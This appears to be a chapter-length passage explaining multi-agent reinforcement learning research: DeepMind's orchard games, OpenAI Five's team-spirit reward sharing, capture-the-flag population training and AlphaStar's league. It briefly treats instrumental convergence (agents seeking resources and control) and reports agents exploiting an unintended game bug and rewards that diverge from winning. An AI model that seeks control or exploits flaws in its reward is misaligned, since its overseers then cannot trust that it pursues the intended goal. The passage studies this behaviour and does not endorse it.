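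The same limit applies to the broader claim, called instrumental convergence, that capable agents will seek resources and control regardless of their goals. In a general-sum game, whether control benefits an agent depends on what the others would have done if left free to act.

### Scarce apples

Two DeepMind projects from 2017 examined how learning agents behave in general-sum games when they can exclude each other. In the first, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a game called Gathering, where two agents collect apples on a grid. An apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set number of frames. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Each agent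 trained its own small network and treated the other as part of the environment.

The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out, then trained agents for 40 million steps in each setting. The agents fired more often when apples were scarce or time-outs were long. This roughly matches the theory. When apples are scarce, most apples one agent takes are lost to the other, so the game is close to zero-sum. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival and wastes time aiming the beam.

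Leibo and colleagues then took peaceful policies from the plentiful settings and aggressive policies from the scarce ones, played them against each other and recorded the average scores. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were peaceful. Two aggressive agents each scored better than a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one, because they took turns removing each other and each got some time alone with the apples.

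Agents with larger networks fired more often. So did agents that gave more weight to distant rewards, presumably because the benefit of a hit comes only later. More capable learners are not always more aggressive, though. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves received more reward if they were close together when one of them caught the prey, and there the larger networks cooperated more. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by suggesting that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is more complex. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

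Dividing the map peacefully can also earn more than fighting in Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model wrote programs to play the game and revised them after feedback. With detailed feedback, it produced a program that assigned each square to the agent who could reach it soonest, and no agent fired. With sparse feedback, it produced a program that divided the map into strips and included rules for chasing and shooting. This program earned less because the agents spent actions on combat. These agents all followed a program written for the whole group, whereas Leibo and colleagues' agents each learned independently.

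### Shutting others out of a shared resource

The apples in Gathering always grow back. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on how many apples the agents left. At each step, an empty spot regrew its apple with probability 0.1 if more than four apples remained nearby, 0.05 if three or four did, and 0.01 if one or two did. If none remained, the spot stayed bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Twelve agents shared the map and learned independently. Each had a beam that removed anyone it hit for 25 steps, again without any direct reward or penalty.

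Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents moved around fairly aimlessly, collected apples and quickly stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. The apples lasted, and the average score was close to its eventual peak. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map by about the middle of each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to remove each other, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. The score recovered and slightly passed its original level.

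The recovery came from agents excluding one another from the harvest, not from holding back. An agent in time-out cannot pick apples, so the conflict reduced the number of harvesters and gave the apples time to grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

Another version gave the beam to just one of the twelve agents. That agent learned to patrol a small territory and keep the others out. It harvested sustainably and earned more than the other eleven, which used up the apples on the rest of the map. An agent that controls a patch has a reason to leave some apples, because it will collect what grows back. Agents trained alone on a map also learned to harvest sustainably.

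Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam back to everyone and divided the map into regions with walls. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. This advantage eventually faded if the regions were equally rich, but it lasted if one region's apples grew back faster. The first agent to learn had no such advantage when regions had more entrances or there were no walls.

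The researchers also compared the average scores of groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. Late in training, an agent did better with the beam than without it, however many others used it, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The group earned most when seven agents did not use it. A moderate amount of exclusion protected the apples, but individual incentives led to more exclusion than was good for the group.

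The agents discovered territorial control on their own, without any reward for using the beam or holding territory. The beam wasn't designed to conserve apples, but they lasted only because it took harvesters out of play for long enough. It's less clear how general the apples' recovery is.

### Reputation, farming and taking turns

*Gossip Agents* (2026), a newer experiment with the same kind of shared orchard, did not report a recovery. Wu and Silva trained ten independent learners with a time-out beam. The average return per agent peaked near 67, then fell to about 50 as the agents learned to deplete the apples. With a reputation system, the return rose above 110. An agent's reputation fell if others saw it eat one of the last two apples in their view, and rose if they saw it stand next to such an apple and leave it. Hitting an agent in good standing also lowered the attacker's reputation,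 but hitting an agent with a bad reputation did not.

The beam thus became a way to punish over-harvesting, and the agents used it more accurately when opinions spread to the whole population. Population-wide sharing gave the highest return but lowered equality, possibly because everyone could then identify an agent with a bad reputation and remove it repeatedly. Sharing opinions only with neighbours kept most of the gains without lowering equality.

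Wu and Silva emphasise that they did not prescribe cooperative strategies. But each agent received its reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as an extra reward at every step, and over hundreds of steps these rewards could add up to more than it earned from apples. Restraint was therefore at least partly rewarded, in the sense used for the four game-playing systems. The experiment is better evidence that how far gossip spreads matters than that agents will learn restraint on their own.

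Sometimes agents can produce more of a scarce resource instead of fighting over it. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents*, Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice between a poor wild food and a nourishing crop that weeds often crowded out. The agents could water the crop, move its seeds and remove the weeds, but they could not keep others from eating it. Small groups learned to farm when the wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to distant rewards. When the wild food was plentiful, they kept foraging. In Gathering, where agents could not grow more apples, scarcity encouraged aggression instead.

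Farming broke down in larger groups because some agents ate the crop without tending it. It became stable again when the researchers let agents learn from others who already farmed. Without exclusion, cooperation in large groups needed some other support.

Agents can also settle a conflict when one side gives way. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two identical learners to cross a grid without colliding. Whichever agent found the goal first learned to go straight, and the other learned to wait or step aside, though the researchers had expected the two to share the effort of avoiding each other. Neither could gain by changing alone, since two agents that both go straight collide. As in the walled orchards, an early lead in learning determined which agent did better.

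Taking turns would be fairer, but simple learners are bad at it. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested groups of two to ten agents that competed repeatedly for one prize. An agent that reached the prize alone received 100 points. If several but not all arrived together, each received a small fixed share, and if all arrived together, nobody received any points. The group would do best by taking turns. Ordinary fairness measures often gave high scores, above 0.9, because they compared total winnings and ignored who won when.

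A measure of actual rotation gave very different results. Ten learners scored about 2.2, meaning they did as well as if that many agents had taken perfect turns and the rest had never won. Random play scores about 3.3, and the learners did worse than chance at every group size. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way today benefits only several rounds later, too late for a simple learner to connect the two. Their agents stored values in a table, and a small neural network tested with three agents did no better. They leave open whether more advanced methods would succeed.

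More capable learners can also have these problems. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that language models trained together on games about dividing goods came to play greedily. A training method that encouraged reciprocity restored cooperation.

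## OpenAI Five: sharing reward among five players

In DeepMind's orchard games, agents competed for apples and each kept whatever reward it earned. OpenAI Five played Dota 2 as a team of five heroes, and its developers could choose how much of each hero's reward went to its teammates. They raised that share during training. They also published the full list of events that earned points, so readers can check how much of the team's cooperation, and of its habit of denying opponents gold, the developers had rewarded directly.

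### One network, five heroes

Each of the five copies of the network chose an action 7.5 times a second, based on about 16,000 numbers from the game's software, including the positions and health of up to 189 units, the heroes' items and abilities, and the time until the next creeps appeared. About 84 per cent of the network's 159 million parameters were in an LSTM, a type of layer that keeps a memory from one step to the next, and each copy had its own memory.

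Teammates share their vision, so these numbers were nearly the same for every copy. The differences included the distance from each unit to the copy's own hero, the terrain around that hero and the copy's previous action. The extra input that identifies the controlled hero let one set of parameters play each hero differently, so the copies avoided the problem of the two guards who both go for the box.

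The final version also let the copies exchange a little information through a step the developers called a cross-hero pool. Each copy first condenses its input into a list of numbers. For each position in the first quarter of that list, the pool takes the largest value among the five copies and passes it to all of them. If the values at one position are 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, all five copies get 0.9. Information that only one copy receives, such as its own last action, can reach the others this way.

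In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI (2018) wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit communication channel. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2018) had expected the game to require at least some communication, such as showing each agent its teammates' latest actions. The pool comes close to that, but it's unclear how much it mattered. Berner and colleagues never trained a network without the inputs that differ between copies, and they think the network may not have needed them. Copies of one network probably need less communication than unfamiliar teammates would, since each copy has only played with teammates that share its parameters and have almost the same view of the game.

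### Team spirit

A reward shared by the whole team raises the credit assignment problem again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one remedy, difference rewards, which compare the team's result with an estimate of the result without one agent's contribution. OpenAI's method was simpler. It credited many events to the hero responsible and then shared part of that credit. The developers called the shared part team spirit, written τ here:

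rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

In this formula, ρᵢ is what hero i earned, ρ̄ is the five heroes' average, and rᵢ is the reward hero i receives in training. If one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2.

| Team spirit | Hero that earned 1 | Each of the other four | Gain to a teammate that repays a loss of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None is enough |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 |
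| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

The five shares always add up to 1, so team spirit changes who gets the reward, not the total. The last column shows how it affects a hero's willingness to make sacrifices. At a team spirit of 0.3, a hero loses 0.76 for each point it gives up and gains 0.06 for each point a teammate earns, so helping increases the hero's own reward only if the teammate gains more than about 12.7 times what the hero loses (0.76/0.06). At 1, helping increases its reward whenever the teammate gains more than the hero loses.

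Berner and colleagues wanted the agents to finish training with a team spirit of 1, where only the team's total reward matters. They started lower because a hero learns to fight sooner when its reward depends mostly on its own actions. To test this, they ran small training runs with different values and measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means the stronger side wins 80 per cent of games. The run with no sharing learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but the run with a team spirit of 0.5 reached 150 and 175 first.

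The version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, so these runs cover only the early part of training. The developers did not test their hypothesis that full sharing works best later. In the main run, they raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1.0. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and the network, and raised its team spirit only to 0.8. After two months, Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. Full sharing was evidently not necessary for that level of play, but the two runs differed in too many ways to show that 0.8 is better.

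Agents may do better if they permanently keep some self-interest. Radke, Larson and Brecht trained agents that could pursue several goals at once in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022). A population earned over 30 per cent more when its agents partly pursued personal or small-group goals than when they all pursued only the goal of the whole population.

Incomplete sharing may also have caused another problem for Rerun. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its holder dies, and anyone can then pick it up. Rerun's agents became less skilled when they began using it, and kept improving without it. The original agents had coped, perhaps because OpenAI introduced the item after their team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suggest that an item that changes hands makes rewards more erratic, so the critic cannot learn to predict them. With full sharing, which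 teammate ends up with the item presumably matters less.

### What earned points

OpenAI Five's developers built their judgement into its training through a list of rewards. They wrote the list at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of Dota 2, and changed it little afterwards. These entries are the most relevant here.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
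| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero that gains it |
| Killing an enemy creep, including the gold and experience | About 0.4 | The hero that kills it |
| Denying a creep | 0.15 | The hero that denies it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
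| Losing the courier | −2 | Every hero on the team |

A team that kills Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, gets the Aegis, an item that brings its holder back to life once. Taking the Aegis earned as much reward as winning the game, and destroying a barracks earned more. But OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so strong that late events would otherwise have dominated training. At minute 40 the factor is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so the reward for a barracks had fallen from 6 to 0.78.

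Each hero's reward was also reduced by the average reward of the five enemies. If a team kept one enemy from collecting 100 gold, that enemy's reward was 0.6 lower and the enemies' average was 0.12 lower, so every hero on the team was 0.12 better off before the adjustment for time, at any level of team spirit. Killing the enemy courier, which brings the enemy heroes their equipment, gave every hero a reward of 2, almost as much as destroying an outer tower.

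Denying a creep was therefore rewarded in two ways. The hero received 0.15, and the enemy's loss of up to 0.4 was worth up to 0.08 to each of the five heroes. With full team spirit, the 0.15 came to 0.03 per hero, so most of the incentive could come from the subtraction. The subtraction also rewarded every other way of denying the enemies gold or experience.

OpenAI said it subtracted the other team's average reward to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations. Without the subtraction, two teams that left each other alone and collected gold would both have scored well, although only one can win a game of Dota 2. The subtraction made the rewards zero-sum, so the earlier argument for taking away an opponent's options applies.

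Rewards for intermediate events can still lead agents away from winning. Potential-based shaping can prevent this by giving each situation s a value Φ(s) and adding a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. This is guaranteed not to change the best way to play, because an agent that gains ground and then loses it gets no lasting benefit. OpenAI modelled its rewards loosely on this idea, but a hero kept its reward for gold even after losing the gold, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold for their rewards.

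An accidental finding during debugging suggests that this gap was real. The developers had once varied team spirit from game to game, hoping to encourage both selfish and selfless styles, and given the network an input for the current value. They soon dropped the idea, but 128 numbers from that input remained in the network. When a team member set them to zero, the network won about 55 per cent of games against the unchanged version, though it earned about the same shaped reward. Berner and colleagues think training had missed the improvement because the reward barely reflected it.

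### What the team learned to do

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the heroes wandered aimlessly in the first training games. After several hours of training, they were collecting gold from creeps and fighting over the middle of the map. After several days, they tried to steal the opponents' bounty runes, which give gold to whoever picks them up, and moved between lanes to gain an advantage. With more training, they became good at the five-hero push, in which the whole team attacks together.

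At one stage all five heroes stayed in a single lane too much and fought anyone who came their way, which earned more in the short term but gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes. The developers responded with the penalty for being in the wrong lane. A program assigned each hero to some of the lanes at random and, until a randomly chosen time in the game, penalized it for leaving them. This could teach the heroes to spread out, but not which hero should go where. When the developers later compared training with and without the assignments, they found little difference in skill, so the heroes might have learned to spread out anyway.

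Early in training, the agents preferred large fights to building up resources. They could win in under 20 minutes if an early fight went well, but if they fell behind, they could not recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later they avoided fights when behind and gathered gold instead. They also began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. The version OpenAI described in June 2018 had given plenty of early gold to its support heroes, who usually get the lowest priority in human teams.

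The rise in team spirit may explain part of this change. A hero that keeps its whole reward loses out when it leaves gold to a teammate. With full sharing, every hero receives a reward of 0.12 for each 100 gold, whoever collects it, so the team can leave the gold to the hero who will use it best. Berner and colleagues did not test this explanation.

OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams do. Moving to another lane usually gives up gold now for a benefit that comes minutes later. In a Reddit question session in April 2019, Przemysław Dębiak, who worked on the project, said the developers had expected early moves across the map to be extremely hard to learn, but that they were not. During training, the developers lengthened the period over which the agents counted future rewards from 60 to 840 seconds. They measured this period as the length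 of a step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. In a separate test, a skilled agent won more games when it continued training with a longer period, up to the longest periods of 6 to 12 minutes.

The 2018 version also learned a strategy that had spread among professionals only in the previous few years. It repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, where a team can collect gold with the least risk, in exchange for control of the enemy's safe lane. The commentator Blitz said he had learned this only after eight years of play, and described the agents as "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". The designers rewarded the agents for lowering the enemies' income, which is part of the strategy's purpose, but not for trading one lane for another, which the agents discovered themselves.

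Agents can learn creep blocking with or without a specific reward for it. A player blocks creeps by walking in front of them to slow them down, so that the fighting takes place closer to the player's own tower. OpenAI's earlier one-against-one agent learned this from a reward written for the purpose. Later, a developer left a two-against-two version training while he was on holiday, and it learned to block creeps without such a reward.

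### What scripts decided

Simple scripts handled ability upgrades, purchases, carried items and the courier. Each hero followed one fixed schedule for upgrading its abilities and another for buying its main equipment, and a rule restocked healing items and other supplies. The script for carried items kept the most valuable ones ready for use.

One of these rules decided which teammates bought the items that serve the whole team, such as wards, which reveal part of the map. A script gave this job to the heroes that the network predicted would finish the game with the least wealth, because human teams do the same. The network could learn which heroes should become rich, but the script made the poorer heroes buy the team's items.

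The policy also did not choose the heroes. A program computed the network's predicted chance of winning for each of the 4,900,896 ways to draw two teams of five from 17 heroes, then made each pick assuming the opponents would respond as well as possible.

The developers tried letting the network choose which items to keep ready, and it did about as well as the script. They removed this feature before the match against OG because training had become unstable. The network did control where wards went but placed them badly, sometimes leaving four in one spot. One developer's theory was that the heroes placed wards only to make room for better items.

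### Training on the result alone

The small run without intermediate rewards gives the best evidence of what the agents could discover for themselves. Each hero received a reward only for the result of the game, which all five shared, and none for its own contribution. The agents also had to count rewards over a period of an hour instead of the usual 180 seconds.

The run reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-coded script that could beat beginners, so the coordinated fights that Berner and colleagues saw late in its games count as discovered. They judged the fights to be coordinated by watching the games and did not measure coordination. Late fights may also have been easier to learn because they happen near the end of the game, whereas an early decision can be almost 20,000 steps before it.

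OpenAI had tried the same thing with its agent for one-on-one games. Without intermediate rewards, the agent learned about ten times more slowly and reached a rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version. More recent work suggests that such gaps can shrink with training. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learned from wins and losses alone and became better than people at Generals.io, a strategy game about territory. In a smaller comparison, agents with extra rewards led those without by 150 rating points after 24 hours, enough to win about 70 per cent of games, and by 90 points after 48 hours, enough to win about 63 per cent.

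### The match against OG

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost to two teams of human players at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. It later won its two games against Team OG in 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training, by then equivalent to about 45,000 years of play. Two games are a small sample, so the thousands of games it then played against the public are a better test of its weaknesses.

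Researchers also used the match to look for signs of joint planning. OpenAI had trained small additional networks to read each copy's memory and predict whether its hero would soon help to destroy a particular enemy building. These predictions did not affect how the agents played. In several attacks during the first game, the networks predicted that all five heroes would take part, and they did. In a few others, the networks predicted that one or two heroes would not take part, and those heroes were busy elsewhere on the map.

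Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) found in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* that such predictions could come 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game, the predictions showed an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, a predicted attack on a tower in the enemy base disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower. Across 1,000 games of self-play, the predictions reached further ahead as training progressed.

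Raiman and colleagues interpret this as evidence of planning. It shows that each copy's memory held information about what its hero would do next. It's weaker evidence of a shared plan, because five copies with nearly the same view of the game could each predict the same attack without accounting for the others' intentions. A network that reads the memory might also be detecting signs that an attack is likely, such as heroes gathering near a weakened tower. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one copy's memory and see whether that hero, or its teammates, called off the attack.

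## Capture the flag: learning with changing teammates

OpenAI Five's heroes always had teammates that ran on the same network. In DeepMind's capture-the-flag project, an agent's partner could be any of the other 29 agents in the population and usually changed from game to game. Jaderberg and colleagues wanted agents that could play with any partner they met, an ability researchers call ad hoc teamwork. Each agent had its own rewards and learned only from its own games.

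Fifteen times a second, an agent received an image of 84 by 84 pixels and responded with one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. The image included the on-screen display that human players see, which showed the status of the flags.

### How a training game came together

For each indoor game, a program generated a new maze of rooms and corridors, with the same layout from either base, and rotated it at random so that agents could not navigate by the sky. For each outdoor game, it picked one of about 1,000 stored landscapes with hills, rocks and cacti. There were so many layouts that agents gained little from memorising a route to the enemy flag.

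The program then drew one agent at random, followed by three others of similar skill. It tracked skill with Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts the gap between two ratings into a chance of winning, and it treated a team's rating as the sum of its players' ratings. If P is the chance that the first agent beats a candidate, the candidate's weight in the draw was

exp(−(P − 0.5)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1/6.

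A candidate of equal skill had a weight of 1. One that the first agent would beat three times in four had a weight of 0.32, and one it would beat nine times in ten, 0.06. This favoured close games, because an agent learns little from a game whose result is almost certain. Finally, the program split the four agents into two teams at random, so an agent's partner in one game could be its opponent in the next.

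During play, each agent's observations, actions and rewards went to the process that trained its network. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games, which add up to about four years.

### Rewards that changed during training

When Jaderberg and colleagues rewarded agents only for the result, the agents learned nothing. The discount factor helps explain this. At γ = 0.99 and 15 steps a second, a reward for winning a five-minute game is worth only 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, of its value at the start of the game. By the measure OpenAI used for Dota 2, these settings give a time horizon of about 7 seconds, compared with 840 seconds for OpenAI Five at the end of its training.

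The agents therefore needed rewards for events during the game. The game's points system distinguished 13 events, and these were the most important ones.

| Event | Good or bad for the agent | Points in the original Quake game |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | Good | 6 |
| Its teammate captures the flag | Good | 5 |
| The agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | Good | 2 |
| The agent picks up the flag | Good | 1 |
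| The agent tags any other opponent | Good | 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent | Bad | 0 |
| The opponents capture the flag | Bad | 0 |

Jaderberg and colleagues decided which events were good and which were bad, but not how much each one mattered. Each agent started with weights of random size between 0.1 and 10, positive for good events and negative for bad ones. On the inner level of training, ordinary reinforcement learning trained the agent's network, using the agent's own weight for each event as the reward. On the outer level, a search adjusted the weights to maximise the chance that the agent's team would win.

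The search method, population-based training, works like selective breeding. At intervals, the program compared two agents from the population, using their ratings to estimate how two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent took on the stronger one's network, reward weights and training settings. Each copied reward weight and training setting then had a 5 per cent chance of moving up or down by 20 per cent. If these chances were independent, about half of copies kept all 13 reward weights unchanged (0.95¹³ is about 0.51). The agent then played 1,000 games before it could change again.

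The paper's wording leaves the size of that gap unclear. As written, an agent copied another if its estimated chance of winning was below 70 per cent, so even two equal agents would copy each other. IEEE Spectrum reported that an agent copied another if its chance was less than 70 per cent of the other agent's. The rule most likely required the stronger agent to have at least a 70 per cent chance of winning, which corresponds to a lead of about 74 rating points per player.

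In *Capture the Flag*, a post about the final version of the work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) wrote that the agents learned "from a single reinforcement signal per match", namely whether their team won. That describes only the outer level, since on the inner level the agents earned rewards throughout the game. The search could not turn a reward for an event into a penalty, because multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign.

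The search was also greedy, a weakness its designers acknowledged. It copied whatever was winning at the time, so a set of weights could spread because it happened to belong to an agent with a good network.

### How behaviour changed with the rewards

Early in training, the agents put a large weight on picking up the enemy flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

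To follow what the agents were doing, Jaderberg and colleagues cut recorded games into two-second clips. They described each moment of a clip with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted 400,000 clips into 32 groups of similar play. The researchers then had each version of the agent play 1,000 games against scripted opponents and measured how much of an average game each group took up.

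The researchers chose the number 32, so it does not mean that the agents had 32 behaviours. The groups also depend on the 56 facts. Waiting in a base or staying near a teammate shows up clearly in facts about rooms and distances, but a two-second clip is too short to show a plan that unfolds over half a minute.

Three of the groups changed noticeably over training. Waiting in the enemy base, which players call base camping, appeared early. Following a teammate became very common about midway through and then almost disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end, as the penalty for enemy captures rose.

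The larger penalty for enemy captures plausibly led to more defence, but the timing alone does not establish this. The opponents were also improving, and better attackers make defence more useful whatever the reward. Continuing the training with the reward weights fixed at their early values would separate the two explanations.

Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the decline of following to the agents learning to cooperate in a more complementary way. Two players who travel together can respond to events in only one part of the map. Following may have been a useful step for agents that had not yet learned what else a partner could do. The researchers also sorted human play into the same 32 groups and found it most similar to the agents' play after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

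### Waiting in the enemy base

When a team captures the enemy flag, the flag reappears in the enemy base, where a waiting player can take it immediately. Suppose crossing the map takes 10 seconds and nobody interferes. Two teammates who run back and forth together capture a flag every 20 seconds, or 15 in a five-minute game. If one of them waits in the enemy base while the other carries a flag home, the waiting player can leave with the next flag at the moment of capture, and the first player runs back to the enemy base to wait for the one after. The pair then captures a flag every 10 seconds, or 30 in a game.

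Base camping is a control strategy because the agent holds the position where the flag will reappear. It is also a joint strategy because the flag doesn't reappear there until a teammate scores or the other team recovers it. In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Max Jaderberg said that camping "is only possible if it is relying on its teammates."

Jaderberg and colleagues saw base camping only in agents with a particular kind of memory. These agents had two LSTMs, one that updated at every step and another that updated every 5 to 20 steps, or about once or twice a second at most settings. The slower one predicted how the situation would develop, and training discouraged the faster one from departing from that prediction without good reason. This encouraged the agents to stick with a course of action, which probably helps with base camping because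 it requires standing still and waiting. The agents also had a separate memory store and learned to recall the entrances to the two bases.

A test without opponents shows more clearly what each part of the method contributed. Jaderberg and colleagues put two copies of the same agent on a new map and counted the flags they captured in a game.

| Agent | Flags per game |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with Quake's own points as rewards | 9 |
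| The same, but trained in a population | 14 |
| The same, with reward weights that the search adjusted | 23 |
| The same, with the two-speed memory | 37 |
| Quake's scripted players | 14 |

The largest gain came from the memory. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute this gain to a coordination strategy that the simpler agents did not learn. But navigating quickly also helps in the test, and the simpler agents appear to have lacked both the separate memory store and the slower LSTM, so better navigation could account for some of the gain.

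The agents learned without human data or scripted tactics, so only two of the four origins apply. Picking up flags and tagging opponents were rewarded. Base camping counts as discovered, because none of the 13 events depends on where a player stands. It was still more closely tied to a reward than ramp locking was in hide-and-seek, since an agent that waits beside the place where the flag appears will soon pick it up, and camping emerged when the agents put the most weight on flag pickups. Following a teammate was also discovered, because it earned no direct reward.

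Home defence is harder to classify because both the behaviour and part of the incentive for it emerged in training. The designers penalised enemy captures, which gives agents a reason to defend. The search then doubled that penalty because agents with a larger one won more often, or at least descended from agents that did.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*, the agents also discovered and exploited a bug that gave an agent a burst of speed when a teammate shot it in the back. Like box surfing, this trick was not part of the intended game.

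### Playing against people and alongside them

Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents on 40 people with experience of first-person games. Each person played two practice games and then seven more, with a random mix of people and agents as teammates and opponents. They did not know which players were agents and could not talk to each other. On maps that were new to everyone, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game on average than a pair of agents. People beat a pair of agents only when partnered with an agent, and then only about 5 per cent of the time.

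PCGamesN reported ratings of just under 1,600 for the agents, just over 1,300 for good human players and about 1,050 for average ones. By the team formula, two players rated 1,600 should beat two rated 1,300 about 97 per cent of the time.

Some of that lead came from speed and aim. The agents hit 80 per cent of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48 per cent for people. When an opponent came into view, they took 258 milliseconds on average to attempt a tag, compared with 559 for people. People did better at long range, where the agents' low-resolution view was a handicap. To correct for aim, the researchers discarded some of the agents' successful tags at random. With accuracy cut to 40 per cent, below the human level, the agents still won about 90 per cent of their games, down from nearly all. But their opponents in this test were scripted players of medium skill, so the result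 does not show how the agents would have done against people.

For the 2019 version of the work, Jaderberg and colleagues ran a better test, in which they trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, or four steps of the game, and matched them against people. Intermediate players won 12 per cent of the time, strong players 21 per cent and professional games testers 30 per cent. The delayed agents tagged about as often as people did but captured, picked up and recovered more flags, so their remaining advantage probably came from where they went and when.

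The people in the tournament had played a few games on these maps and could not plan together. Two testers who could talk to each other and practised for twelve hours won a quarter of their games against the original agents.

After the tournament, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. That is encouraging for agents that had never trained with people, but players may give high ratings to any teammate who captures many flags.

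### Cooperation without a shared network

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents were not really collaborating, because they only reacted to the game and did not exchange messages. Whether he is right depends on what counts as collaboration. Base camping is a joint strategy, but an agent can do it without any idea of what its partner intends.

The agents also needed messages less than Riedl's objection suggests, because the game displayed some of what a teammate would have told them. Jaderberg and colleagues found a single neuron in one agent's network that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. They also trained simple classifiers to read facts about the game from the agent's memory at different points in training. Facts about the bases and the flag became readable before facts about the teammate's situation. This order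 fits the sequence of behaviours, since an agent can divide work with a partner only if it keeps track of what the partner is doing.

Independent learning has a drawback that parameter sharing avoids. A teammate is part of each agent's environment, so that environment keeps changing as the teammate learns. Random partners add to the problem because they differ from game to game, but they also prevent an agent from relying on one partner's habits. Camping in the enemy base, for example, helps an agent only if most of the partners it meets will carry a flag home.

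However, the 30 agents were not entirely independent. Whenever a weak agent copied a stronger one, the two had the same network until further training made them differ. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that this limits how far agents can specialise, and Jaderberg and colleagues list the difficulty of keeping the population diverse among the method's limitations. Many teammates were therefore probably closely related and played in similar ways, which would have made it easier for them to work together. AlphaStar's developers later addressed the diversity problem by adding agents trained to beat the others in the population.

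## AlphaStar: a league of opponents that search for weaknesses

AlphaStar's developers gave their agents varied opponents by saving hundreds of the agents' past versions and training some agents only to find flaws in others.

One network commands all of AlphaStar's units, so the collective part of the project is the league. Its members have different jobs, just as one hider fetched a box while another moved the ramp, but AlphaStar's developers assigned these jobs.

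### Why self-play can go in circles

StarCraft II players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the finished system, compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Immortals beat Stalkers, Stalkers beat Void Rays because they can shoot at aircraft, and Void Rays beat Immortals because they fly and Immortals cannot shoot upwards. If self-play starts with an agent that mostly builds Immortals, the second version learns to build Void Rays, the third Stalkers, and the fourth Immortals again. Each version beats the one before it, but the fourth is no stronger than the first.

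Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, identify transitivity as the assumption behind self-play that fails here. In a transitive game, each agent v has a strength f(v) and its result against w is f(v) − f(w), so an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier, weaker ones. They prove that any two-player zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others.

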